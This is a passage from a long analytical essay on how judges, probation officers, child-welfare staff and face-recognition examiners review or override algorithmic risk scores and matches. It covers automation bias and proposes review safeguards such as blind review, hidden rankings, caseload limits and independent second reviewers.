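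Years of experience did not predict which group a judge belonged to, nor did gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree or a past career as a prosecutor. Judges who had worked in law enforcement were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. This was the only statistically significant relationship among the eight characteristics tested, and it was only narrowly significant. Even if none of the eight made a difference, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one such result. Barring former police officers from reviewing scores on this evidence would be unfair, but the evidence gives no reason to exempt them from a test.

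High-skill and low-skill judges also overrode the tool about equally often and for people with similar scores. A limit on overrides like Virginia's would therefore restrict the judges who improve on the tool as much as those who make its results worse.

The differences between judges seem to be more than luck. Among the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half of their caseload, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for statistical noise. However, nothing on a judge's CV predicts who will perform better.

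### What the better judges did with extra information

High-skill and low-skill judges used the tool's inputs in much the same way. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's release decisions using only those inputs, and the two models performed almost identically. The high-skill judges did better than the model that imitated them, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The difference in skill therefore probably comes from how the judges used information the tool lacked.

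The low-skill judges were less likely than the high-skill ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is much help in predicting misconduct. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors noted in the report, which do predict misconduct.

Low-skill judges also reacted more strongly after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over their next four shifts, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. Among judges overall, the response mainly affected people the tool rated as low-risk and did not noticeably reduce misconduct. The gap between the two groups is uncertain, but the low-skill judges clearly let one case influence their decisions in others.

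Low-skill judges were about 10 percentage points more likely than high-skill judges to set money bail for people with the same score. Bail is hard to set well because the report contained nothing about a defendant's finances. A judge who sets the same bail for two men may release the more dangerous one and jail the safer one because only the first can pay. High-skill judges more often required supervision, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or no contact with the victim.

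Those conditions may account for some of the better judges' success. If treatment keeps a defendant out of trouble, the judge who ordered it will see less misconduct among released defendants without having predicted it any better. A court would welcome that result either way, but if the conditions are responsible, it would need to teach judges which condition suits which defendant, as well as whom to release.

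In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones said that when deciding whether to set money bail, they put less weight on demographic facts such as race and more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The sample was small and the judges were describing their own reasoning, but their answers are consistent with the findings from the court records.

### When a judge has other aims

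A judge may knowingly release a defendant who is more likely to miss court, for example because the defendant is the only carer for his children. The study would count the result as poor prediction even if the judge had estimated the risk perfectly.

Angelova and colleagues reply that the law bars this city's bail judges from pursuing such aims. They may consider a defendant's circumstances only as far as these bear on the risk of misconduct, and they are explicitly told so. A judge who released the carer out of sympathy would still have failed to do what the law requires.

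The researchers also tested whether judges had other aims. Judges who cared mainly about violent crime might look unskilled if missed court dates counted equally, but the results were similar when only arrests for violence counted. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among people with the same risk, which suggests that judges were not accepting more misconduct in order to treat racial groups more equally. Judges who favoured a particular group should still have done well among other defendants, but at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group the researchers examined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

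These checks make other aims an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, but they can't detect a motive that affects decisions in all these groups, as sympathy for carers might. Judges sometimes respond to pressures unrelated to a defendant's risk. In a later study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

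The legal part of the reply doesn't work for sentencing, where judges may lawfully weigh punishment and other aims alongside the risk of a new crime. A sentencing judge who departs from a score could be right about both the risk and the law. The reviewer should have to state whether an override rests on a different prediction or on another aim, because only a different prediction can be checked against what happened later.

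### Overrides by federal probation officers

The US federal probation system uses the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to decide how closely officers supervise people in the community. Officers score 15 items, and the total of 0 to 18 points places the person in one of four levels: low, low/moderate, moderate or high. An officer may change the level with a supervisor's approval.

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined the first assessments of 259,571 people. Officers overrode 10.6% of these assessments, and about 99% of the overrides moved the person to a higher level. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) had earlier found an override rate of 9.4% across 58,524 assessments.

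About half the overrides followed official policy on certain groups, mainly people convicted of sex offences. The rest were discretionary. The table shows how well the risk level predicted a new arrest within two years, before and after the override. The AUC covers only people whose level an officer changed.

| Kind of override | Share of all people assessed | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
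| Policy on sex offences | 4.8% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 0.7% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 5.1% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 10.6% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Among people with an override, 16.9% of those moved to the moderate level had a new arrest, as did 16.9% of those moved to the high level. The officers' choice of the highest level over the one below it therefore did not predict who was more likely to be arrested.

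The discretionary overrides are the fairest test of the officers' own judgment, and they reduced accuracy much less than the policy on sex offences did. Officers most often cited substance abuse (25%), mental health problems (14%), evidence of noncompliance (12%) or a violent history (12%). The tool already scores some of these factors, including substance abuse, so officers may often have counted them twice. In the 2016 study, some officers cited electronic monitoring or unpaid financial penalties, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that these overrides had more to do with workload than with risk. Supervisors could have rejected any of the discretionary overrides, so review by a supervisor did not reliably screen out weak reasons.

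The policy on sex offences, by contrast, recommended that officers start people at the highest level while they reviewed each case thoroughly. An AUC based on arrests for any crime counts a shoplifting charge the same as a rape charge, and an agency might reasonably take extra care over the more serious harm. That would be a good reason for temporary caution, but it wouldn't make the new level a better prediction.

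Closer supervision might also have prevented some crimes, which would make a correct override look wrong. Cohen and colleagues reply that the total arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels, but sorting the same people into different levels can't change how many of them were arrested. A better answer is that, in the 2016 study, people with an override had arrest rates similar to those of others with the same original level. If officers had correctly spotted people who were more dangerous than their scores suggested, closer supervision would have had to cancel out the extra danger almost exactly. It is more likely that the original scores were about right.

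Accuracy can also fall when most overrides are lenient. In a Canadian study that Cohen and colleagues reviewed, officers lowered 144 people's risk levels and raised 93, and predictions for these people became less accurate. Among about 11,000 young people in Ohio, however, accuracy fell by too little to rule out chance.

### Parole officers in Georgia

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a working paper on parole in Georgia, seems to contradict the federal results. It studied people released between 2013 and 2015. A score from 1 to 10 led to a recommendation of standard supervision (1 to 5), high supervision (6 to 8) or specialised supervision (9 or 10). Parole officers could override the recommendation. The paper examined 8,352 cases with scores next to a cut-off (5, 6, 8 and 9).

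When officers overrode the tool to supervise people more closely, those people were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less likely to have a new arrest within three years than people whose officers followed the tool. Overrides that loosened supervision made no significant difference.

The paper's summary lists 1,254 harsh overrides and 941 lenient ones, but the totals are reversed in its breakdown by supervision level. Both places give arrest rates of about 55% after a harsh override and 63% after a lenient one, so the two counts were probably swapped, but not the findings.

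These results don't show that officers predicted reoffending better than the tool. Closer supervision may itself reduce reoffending. If it does, a harsh override would help even if the officer had picked the person at random. If officers predicted well but their supervision had no effect, the people they moved up would be arrested more often than others with the same score, which is the reverse of the Georgia result.

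Officers also didn't choose at random whom to move up. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers picked those who seemed more dangerous, so the true benefit of closer supervision may be even larger than the study's estimate. People with harsh overrides had more convictions for violence, but they were also slightly older and had fewer previous arrests for drug and property crimes, both of which usually suggest a lower risk. The researchers adjusted for these differences where their data allowed, but couldn't adjust for whatever else the officers had noticed.

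The federal and Georgia findings can both be correct, because an override may be a poor prediction and still lead to a useful intervention. An agency that values the intervention should test whether closer supervision works and whom it helps most. If it works for most people near the cut-off, changing the cut-off would be fairer than letting the decision depend on which officer someone gets.

### Why untrained people sometimes match an algorithm

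In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) asked whether predicting reoffending takes any expertise. They recruited people online, most of whom had no background in criminal justice. Participants read a short description of a Florida defendant, covering age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether the person would reoffend within two years. Their combined answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, the commercial tool in the *Loomis* case.

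Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got almost the same result, but algorithms beat people on the study's three other datasets. Dressel and Farid had helped their participants by telling them after every answer whether they were right. When Lin and colleagues removed this feedback, people fell much further behind. The very short descriptions in the original experiment had also helped participants. Algorithms outperformed people when both had more risk factors to work with.

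Feedback probably helped by showing participants how common reoffending was, since people who never learn the rate may predict reoffending far too often. A longer description makes a person more likely to be distracted by an irrelevant fact, whereas an algorithm can weigh the extra facts consistently.

Bail judges have long files and little feedback, which are the conditions that favour the algorithm. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, when a released defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime, the new case generally went to a different judge from the one who had released him. The researchers suggest giving judges regular feedback on the people they released who later committed misconduct, including facts the tool doesn't use, but they didn't test whether this would help.

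In both online experiments, participants saw only written facts of the sort a tool can also use. The results show how well people can perform an algorithm's task, but they provide little evidence about a reviewer's main advantage, which is that a judge may recognise an important fact the algorithm lacks.

### What a qualification should test

The research doesn't establish a pass mark for reviewers of risk scores, but it does suggest what to test. A probation service could require staff to pass such a test before they can override a score. A court that can't require this of its judges could use the same exercises in their training. Most of the exercises should have known answers, because judging reviewers by what later happens in their cases takes years and depends heavily on luck.

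Applicants should first explain a score in plain numbers, such as how many of 100 people who received it were arrested again. They should then review perhaps 30 case files, some with mistakes planted in the tool's inputs, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name. Each file should also list several possible reasons for an override, and the applicant must mark which ones the tool already counts, which are new and relevant, and which predict little. The agency needs local data to write the answer key, since a missing telephone number may matter in one city and not in another.

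To test whether applicants can ignore noise, the agency could include pairs of files that differ only in one irrelevant detail and place them far apart in the test. Halfway through, it could also have applicants read a report of a violent crime committed by someone on bail, then check whether they treat low-risk defendants more harshly in the second half. An applicant who often changes a decision for reasons like these should practise with feedback and retake the test.

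The last part can be a forecasting exercise in which applicants rank old cases by risk using the whole file, and the agency compares their AUC with the tool's. The cases should come from judges who released nearly everyone, so that few outcomes are missing. Even with 200 cases, half of them ending in misconduct, an applicant's AUC would have a margin of error of about 0.07. Someone who scored 0.60 against the tool's 0.67 might only have been unlucky, so the agency should fail applicants on this part only if they do far worse than the tool.

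For supervision and parole, the test should also require applicants to explain what they would do about the risk and why that would help this particular person. An officer may correctly judge that someone is likely to relapse into drug use but order more frequent office visits when the person needs treatment.

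## Why reviewers defer to the machine, and how to arrange the review against it

An examiner who passes every test may still approve a wrong match at work, where the software's answer is already on the screen. Other reviewers ignore the output entirely. An agency can influence both habits because it decides what reviewers see, in what order, and how long they have.

### Why agreeing is easier

Accepting an output takes far less attention than checking it properly. People took this kind of shortcut long before courts had risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni, in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A busy judge can rely on a risk score in the same way.

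An output can also draw attention away from what it leaves out. Researchers say someone makes an error of commission when they act on a wrong output, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. An officer in a camera van who watches only the alert screen could make an error of omission by missing a wanted man walking past.

Reviewers are more tempted to defer to the machine when their workload is heavy. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier studies which found that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance on decision aids.

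Reviewers also trust a system more when it has a good record. In Western Australia, about 31 of every 32 camera alerts were correct, so an officer could go weeks without seeing a wrong one and have little reason to expect one. Reviewers may also assume the system knows more than they do. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

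Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues shows that people rely less on an algorithm after watching it make the same mistake repeatedly.

### When disagreeing has a personal cost

A reviewer can think that an output is wrong and follow it anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this behaviour mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. The judge in their model combines the recommendation sensibly with what she learns in court. But if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong, she suffers an extra loss, such as an audit, public criticism or stronger regret.

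To illustrate their model with invented numbers, suppose that jailing someone who would have behaved well does 1 unit of harm, and releasing someone who goes on to offend does 3.

1. With no recommendation, releasing a defendant whose risk is *p* has an expected cost of 3*p*, and jailing him has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 25%, so the judge releases anyone at or below that level.
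2. Now the tool recommends jail, and the judge would suffer 2 extra units if she released him and he offended. The expected cost of release rises to 5*p*, and the cut-off falls to about 17%.
3. If the tool recommends release instead, and wrongly jailing him against that advice would cost her 1 extra unit, the expected cost of jail becomes 2(1 − *p*). The cut-off rises to 40%.

Suppose a judge considers the software's recommendation to jail a man and still puts his risk at 20%. She thinks he should go free, but she jails him to protect herself. Teaching her more about risk scores wouldn't help, because her estimate isn't the problem. The court would have to change what happens to her after a reasonable release goes wrong.

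In practice, the extra cost is probably much higher for a mistaken release, since the public rarely notices a needless detention.

The model doesn't show how large the downsides of disagreeing with a recommendation are in real courts. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Alex Albright, who isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that they changed how judges weighed risks. But judges in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied still disagreed with the tool often, releasing 54% of the people it would have detained.

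### Faces shown with an answer attached

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. They compared ratings made with and without a label giving an earlier decision about whether the faces belonged to the same person.

Howard and colleagues found that the labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before calling a pair a match, moving their ratings by a full step on the scale. The campaign site Privacy SOS gives the example of a volunteer who answers "I am somewhat certain" that the faces show the same person when they would otherwise have answered "I am not sure". Volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones equally well with and without labels, which they would not have done if the labels had made them pay less attention.

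A step of that size could decide whether detectives hear about a suspect. If a force passes on every match that a reviewer is "somewhat certain" about, the label alone could lead it to give detectives a lookalike's name. Telling reviewers to concentrate harder may not prevent this, since the volunteers in the experiment were already looking carefully enough to tell the pairs apart.

It is sometimes reasonable to be swayed by a label. If software is usually right, a reviewer should be somewhat more willing to accept a match that it proposes. The harm comes when a detective counts the software and the reviewer as two separate opinions in favour of the match, even though the reviewer's opinion already includes the software's.

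Face recognition algorithms appear to influence people's judgments more when faces are harder to see. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found this for masked faces. Blurred CCTV stills may have a similar effect, though blur hides different parts of the face than a mask does.

People with an automated aid can also accept its errors and overrule its correct answers in the same session. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, gave participants the answers of a simulated face recognition system. This made them more accurate, but never as accurate as the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even when it was wrong only about pairs that more than 89% of people normally judge correctly, and they overruled many of its correct answers.

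### Fingerprint examiners and the order of the list

In most experiments on automation bias, participants know they are in an experiment, which may make them more careful. For *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) instead placed test material in the ordinary casework of 23 fingerprint examiners, who didn't know about the study. Each examiner received 160 marks of medium or low quality, each with a computer-generated list of 10 or 20 candidates, and had to judge every candidate. Altogether they made 55,200 comparisons.

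Most lists contained no match. In the others, the researchers put the true match at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. Different examiners received the same mark with its match in different places, so the prints couldn't account for any difference in their answers.

The examiners missed 27% of the true matches, either by ruling them out or by calling them inconclusive. The match's position on the list made no statistically clear difference by itself. They got 26% wrong when the match was at the top, 28% near the top, 31% near the bottom and 26% at the bottom. But the ranking apparently affected where they spent their effort. They spent longest on the top candidate, and when they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower on the list.

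False identifications were rare. There were 49, and the researchers thought 37 might have been slips, such as clicking the wrong button. Most of the false identifications named one of the first two candidates on the list, whether or not the possible slips are counted. In the 20-candidate lists that included the true match, all four false identifications named a candidate ranked above the match.

This last result doesn't fully prove that position caused the errors, though Dror and Wertheim regard it as proof because the examiners had passed over a better match further down the list. The computer had ranked the wrong candidates by similarity, so the ones at the top were also the closest lookalikes. The resemblance could have fooled an examiner, who then missed the true match for some other reason. The evidence that position caused missed matches is stronger, because the researchers put the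 same print at different positions in the list.

The study's database, with about 3,000 sets of prints, also contained far fewer lookalikes than a national police database would. False identifications could be more common in real searches, and the researchers warn against reading their figures as error rates.

### Police officers who liked advice they agreed with

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just like I thought* (2023), tested how Dutch police officers respond to a recommendation that goes against their experience. They sent an online survey to about 400 officers and used answers from 124. Each officer read up to three short scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. The officer had to choose one of two places on a map to help cut off the offenders' escape, and a mock AI system recommended one of them.

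In interviews beforehand, officers said that people who rob cash machines almost always flee by motorway in fast cars. The researchers therefore put one of the two places in that scenario near the motorway, where most officers would want to go, and the other away from it. They chose at random which place the system recommended and whether it gave a reason. The table shows how much officers trusted the recommendation, from 1 (no trust at all) to 7 (complete trust), across 294 completed scenarios.

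| Recommendation | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Against the officers' usual judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with the officers' usual judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted the advice more when it fitted their experience, and those who trusted it more were more likely to follow it. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following it by about 28%, although this result was only just statistically significant. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers show selective adherence, meaning they trust AI when it confirms what they already thought rather than follow it blindly.

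The effect was modest. Officers rated even the unwelcome advice above 4 out of 7, at most about half a point below the welcome advice. Their scepticism was also partly reasonable, since someone who knows that robbers usually take the motorway has grounds for doubting a system that sends police elsewhere. The researchers measured trust and agreement but not whether officers chose the better place, so we can't tell whether this scepticism would have helped or harmed the search.

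Selective adherence does more damage when an officer's belief is a prejudice, because a fairer algorithm would do little to change that officer's decisions. Selten and colleagues also caution that automation bias has mostly appeared in fields with a long history of very reliable systems, such as aviation. Dutch officers might become more deferential after ten years with a tool that was nearly always right.

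The system's explanations made no significant difference to trust. A more recent experiment, *"Even explanations…"*, tested retired police officers and members of the public with a predictive policing system. It suggests that explanations can even be harmful.

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared explanations given as text, pictures or both. The combined version made retired officers trust the system more but didn't lead to better decisions. An agency that buys a system because it provides explanations could end up with reviewers who are more confident but no more accurate.

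### Judges who ignored the score

In laboratory studies, algorithmic advice about reoffending has had fairly small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants in a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing the advice. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the advice differed from the original prediction. If the two differed in 30% of cases, for example, participants would have changed their predictions in nearly a quarter of the disagreements.

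Green and Chen (2019) found that people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The recommendations reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, although they affected the two groups differently when defendants were high-risk. Participants relied on the algorithm too little, which is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias.

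Some judges ignore the machine's advice. Since 2020, courts in Pennsylvania have had a tool that estimates the risk of a new conviction within three years of release from prison. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time". The commission also found, in its own early analysis, that the tool had made no difference to sentences.

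Pruss blames this on the way the state introduced the tool rather than on a dislike of algorithms, since even judges who strongly supported risk assessment criticised it. The tool was supposed to prompt background reports, but counties had different habits about ordering them, and judges were poorly informed about the tool. After years of public criticism, the commission had also removed most of its content. Instead of a score, judges saw a small box that read "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else.

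This is weak evidence that judges would resist a clear recommendation to jail someone, since the Pennsylvania box gave them so little to follow. Also, only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview, and she thinks those who did were probably more familiar with such tools than most judges.

A 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too much on risk tools, and in Virginia the recommendations' influence shrank over time. But a low rate of agreement doesn't show that judges disagree in the right cases. Pruss cites research from Kentucky, where judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was black than when a similar defendant was white. The tool increased the racial gap in pretrial release, even though those judges didn't follow it blindly.

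### Child-welfare staff who noticed wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can resist a faulty score comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most reports a score from 1 to 20. If it predicted a high enough risk that a child would end up in care, it marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

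The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong information into some of the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff had seen. Researchers could not ethically have planted such errors in real cases, so the fault created a rare natural experiment.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. They were even better at noticing when a score was too low. Of the cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported their choices, as social workers opened a case or provided services for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

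Several features of the hotline probably helped. Staff could still look up the original records, which often contained correct information that the tool had lost. They had time to do so, and they had learned the job before the tool was introduced. People hired later, who have never made the decision without a score, might do worse.

The 57% can't be read as the share of errors that staff failed to catch, because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. A case that should have scored 17 could still deserve an investigation after the tool showed 18. Except at the highest scores, staff were much worse at spotting scores that were too high, which is the error that matters most to a defendant awaiting bail.

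These studies suggest that the danger varies with the kind of output. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias mostly concerns diagnosis, where someone could in principle know the right answer now. Research on aversion mostly concerns forecasts about people. Because a face match is a diagnosis, an agency that reviews face matches should worry most about reviewers who adopt the software's answer. Risk scores are forecasts, so a court that uses them should worry at least as much about judges who use a score only when they agree with it.

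### Ask for a judgment before showing the output

The most direct protection is the blind review described earlier, in which reviewers answer before they see the system's output. A court's software could enforce this by locking a judge's provisional decision before displaying the score. Blind review is impossible for live alerts, so a police force has to rely on other safeguards there.

The evidence for this step is mostly indirect. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, the label changed people's ratings, and it can't influence a rating made before it appears. The 7% figure from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also suggests that people usually stick to their first answer. That makes reviewers less likely to adopt a wrong output, but equally less likely to correct their own mistakes when the output is right.

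An agency should therefore decide in advance what happens when the reviewer and the tool disagree. For a face match, the simplest rule is to stop the identification until other evidence settles the disagreement. A judge whose estimate is far from the score could reread the file and note which fact explains the gap. If the tool doesn't use that fact, such as a recent move into treatment, the judge has a reason to keep the original decision. Otherwise, the score deserves more weight.

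New staff could also spend their first months working without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the hotline staff may have done well because they had learned to read the raw records. But nobody has tested whether starting without the tool makes people better reviewers.

### Hide the score and the rank

A reviewer who has to open a candidate list can still work without seeing the software's similarity scores and ranking. The force should also hide which candidate the detectives favour. The reviewer will know that the software selected every face on the list, but not which one it ranked highest.

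Hiding the rank is probably more useful than hiding the scores. Dror and Wertheim found that the scores affected fingerprint examiners less than the ranking did, although in one experiment examiners spent longer on candidates with higher scores. The EDPS recommends that systems display confidence scores to help people judge how reliable an output is. An agency can follow that advice and still protect the reviewer's first judgment by showing the scores afterwards.

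McLaughlin and Spiess propose that a risk-score tool give no recommendation when its estimate of the better decision is least certain. The judge could then use what she had learned in court without facing a penalty for disagreeing with the tool. In Dane County, the tool might have withheld its recommendation for both the 22-year-old and the 23-year-old in the shoplifting example, whose scores fell on opposite sides of the cut-off.

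They also show that if judges have the most to lose when they overrule "jail", the designer should make the tool recommend jail less often. This could be hard to defend in public, because the tool would recommend release for some people whom an ordinary calculation would mark for jail. It is easier to explain why a tool makes no recommendation. Both ideas come from a mathematical model, though, and judges may not respond as it predicts. The Pennsylvania tool shows that judges can easily lose interest in a tool that tells them too little.

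### Shuffle the candidates, after a trial

Shuffling the list would stop reviewers from giving the top candidate more time simply because it is at the top. It would also be easy, since the software would only need to show the same candidates in random order.

The results so far are mixed. In a second experiment, Dror and Wertheim reordered some of the lists, and the odds that an examiner would miss a true match rose by nearly half. In a third, reordering had no clear effect. The ranking is often right in ordinary work, so examiners without it may spend less time on the most likely candidate. The researchers thought it premature to recommend random order.

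However, they didn't test the arrangement a force would use, in which reviewers know the order is random and so have no reason to favour the top of the list. Their examiners believed the ranking was genuine, even in lists where it meant nothing. A force could try this arrangement on old cases before adopting it, and count the extra misses and the false matches it avoids. A few more misses might be acceptable in a burglary inquiry, where a false match could put an innocent person in a cell, but not in a search for a kidnapped child.

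### Limit the caseload

Fingerprint examiners in Dror and Wertheim's first experiment made more errors on true matches when they spent less time on them. The researchers warn that this is only a correlation, since some examiners may have given up quickly on the worst prints, and more time wouldn't necessarily have prevented those errors. Even so, the ranking of the list did the most harm in quick comparisons, which is a good reason not to rush examiners.

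Dividing reviewers' working time by the number of faces they must compare shows whether a caseload is plausible. The Australian passport staff described earlier checked an average of 60 candidate lists a day. Over eight hours without a break, that allows eight minutes per list, which is one minute per face if the list has eight faces and 24 seconds if it has 20. A force can't expect reviewers to compare features in detail at that pace.

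No study provides a safe maximum speed for reviewers. An agency could have them work through old cases at different speeds and set the limit at the point where slowing down further no longer improves accuracy. It could also shorten the candidate lists, since examiners spent less time on each candidate when there were 20 than when there were 10. But shorter lists will sometimes leave out the right person, so the agency should first check how often its software ranks the true match below tenth.

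### Record reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer to others for their decisions. Asking for written reasons is one way to make reviewers accountable. But if an agency asks for reasons only after an override, it adds to the personal penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model and pushes reviewers towards agreeing with the machine. Asking for reasons either way, as suggested earlier for face matches, puts the same burden on both choices.

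Reviewers should also record their reasons with their first judgment, before they see the system's answer, because a reviewer who writes afterward can easily find features that support it. They can add a note if the answer later changes their mind. An auditor could then see whether an examiner noticed a matching scar before or after learning that the software had ranked that candidate highest.

Requiring a supervisor's signature doesn't have to stop staff from overriding the machine. Staff at the Allegheny hotline closed about a third of the cases marked as mandatory, although each closure needed a supervisor's approval. Supervisors evidently approved often enough for staff to keep asking. In an office where supervisors usually refused, the same requirement would probably prevent most overrides.

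### Add a second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first misses, but only by looking at the evidence afresh. Suppose each reviewer approves 20% of the false matches they see. Out of 100 false matches, the first approves 20. If the second judges those 20 independently, only 4 pass both reviewers.

Now suppose the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time. Of the 20 false matches the first reviewer approved, he approves 10 without looking properly. He judges the other 10 for himself and approves 2. In total, 12 false matches get through, compared with 4 under independent review, so he catches 8 instead of 16.

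Two reviewers also reject more true matches than one does. The table assumes that each reviewer wrongly rejects 25% of true matches, and that a match must pass both.

| Arrangement | False matches approved, out of 100 | True matches approved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 75 |
| Two independent reviewers | 4 | 56 |
| Second copies the first half the time | 12 | 66 |
| Second always copies the first | 20 | 75 |

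Fingerprint laboratories already use a second examiner to verify a match, but the second may copy the first. Dror and Wertheim cite a 2009 study of the verification stage by Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim, who found strong evidence that contextual information can bias some fingerprint specialists. A respected colleague's name on the first report is that kind of information. The EU's two-person rule for face matches doesn't expressly forbid telling the second person who made the first check.

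If the second reviewer receives only matches that the first approved, each case reveals the first reviewer's decision even when the first report is hidden. The force should mix in a similar number of rejected matches. This takes more time, but it also gives the second reviewer a chance to find true matches that the first wrongly rejected.

Even a blind second review can catch fewer errors than expected, because some lookalikes fool almost everyone. Suppose every reviewer approves the 10 most convincing of the 100 false matches, and one in nine of the other 90. Each reviewer still approves 20 in total. But two reviewers working separately would both approve the 10 convincing ones and about 1 of the rest, so 11 would get through instead of the 4 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. That is nearly as bad as copying half the time.

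Experts can share a mistake too, as the Mayfield case showed. A force can reduce this risk by choosing a second reviewer who is likely to make different mistakes, for example by pairing a super-recogniser with a trained examiner. It should also estimate the benefit by having both reviewers judge the same old cases with known answers and counting the false matches that both approve.

If the two reviewers disagree, the detective shouldn't be free to look for a third who will approve the match. If reviewers work independently and each approves 20% of false matches, the chance that at least two out of three approve a given false match is about 10%, compared with 4% when there are only two reviewers and both must agree. A force that wants a third opinion in difficult cases should keep that reviewer blind as well, and require all three to agree before it treats anyone as a suspect.

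## Checking a face match before an arrest

Even when two examiners independently agree on a match, they have only compared photographs. Before making an arrest, police also have to check whether the person could have committed the offence. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent more than five months in jail over a face match before her bank records cleared her.

### From the search to the arrest

In the UK, the investigating officer reviews the operator's match and considers the other evidence, according to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition*. New York's police policy requires a second reviewer and a supervisor's approval before investigators receive a name, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. The procedure below combines these checks with others that could have prevented recent wrongful arrests.

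1. Check the image. The operator confirms that the face is large enough, evenly lit and turned towards the camera, and asks for the original video if someone has sent a photograph of a screen. The operator also asks where the picture came from, because the photograph on a forged identity card may not show the person who used the card.
2. Run the search. The operator records who asked for it, which software and databases it used, and any editing of the image.
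3. Compare the faces. A tested examiner compares the unknown face with the candidates, and a second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first answer. Either may reject every candidate.
4. Report the match as intelligence and not as evidence of identity. The report describes the quality of the image and says how many candidates the software returned.
5. Make independent enquiries. A detective looks for other evidence that the person committed the offence, and just as hard for evidence that they were somewhere else.
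6. Get a supervisor's decision. A supervisor from outside the investigation reads the file and writes down what links the person to the offence apart from the match.
7. Apply for a warrant. The application tells the judge that a face search produced the name, and includes any evidence that points away from the suspect. Police in England and Wales can often arrest without a warrant, so the supervisor may be the last person to check.

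The report in step 4 should leave out the similarity score, because detectives can easily misread it. A score of 93% measures how close two images are on the software's own scale, not the chance that they show the same person. If the offender isn't on file, that chance is zero for every candidate, however high the score.

Police departments don't always follow their written procedures. New York's police watchdog found that about a third of the searches recorded by the department's Intelligence Division in 2024 and 2025 were marked as not reviewed by a supervisor. Biometric Update reports that the department's software also included a paintbrush and other editing tools that department policy didn't permit. An examiner who receives a retouched face may choose the candidate who best matches the retouching.

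### What is left without the match

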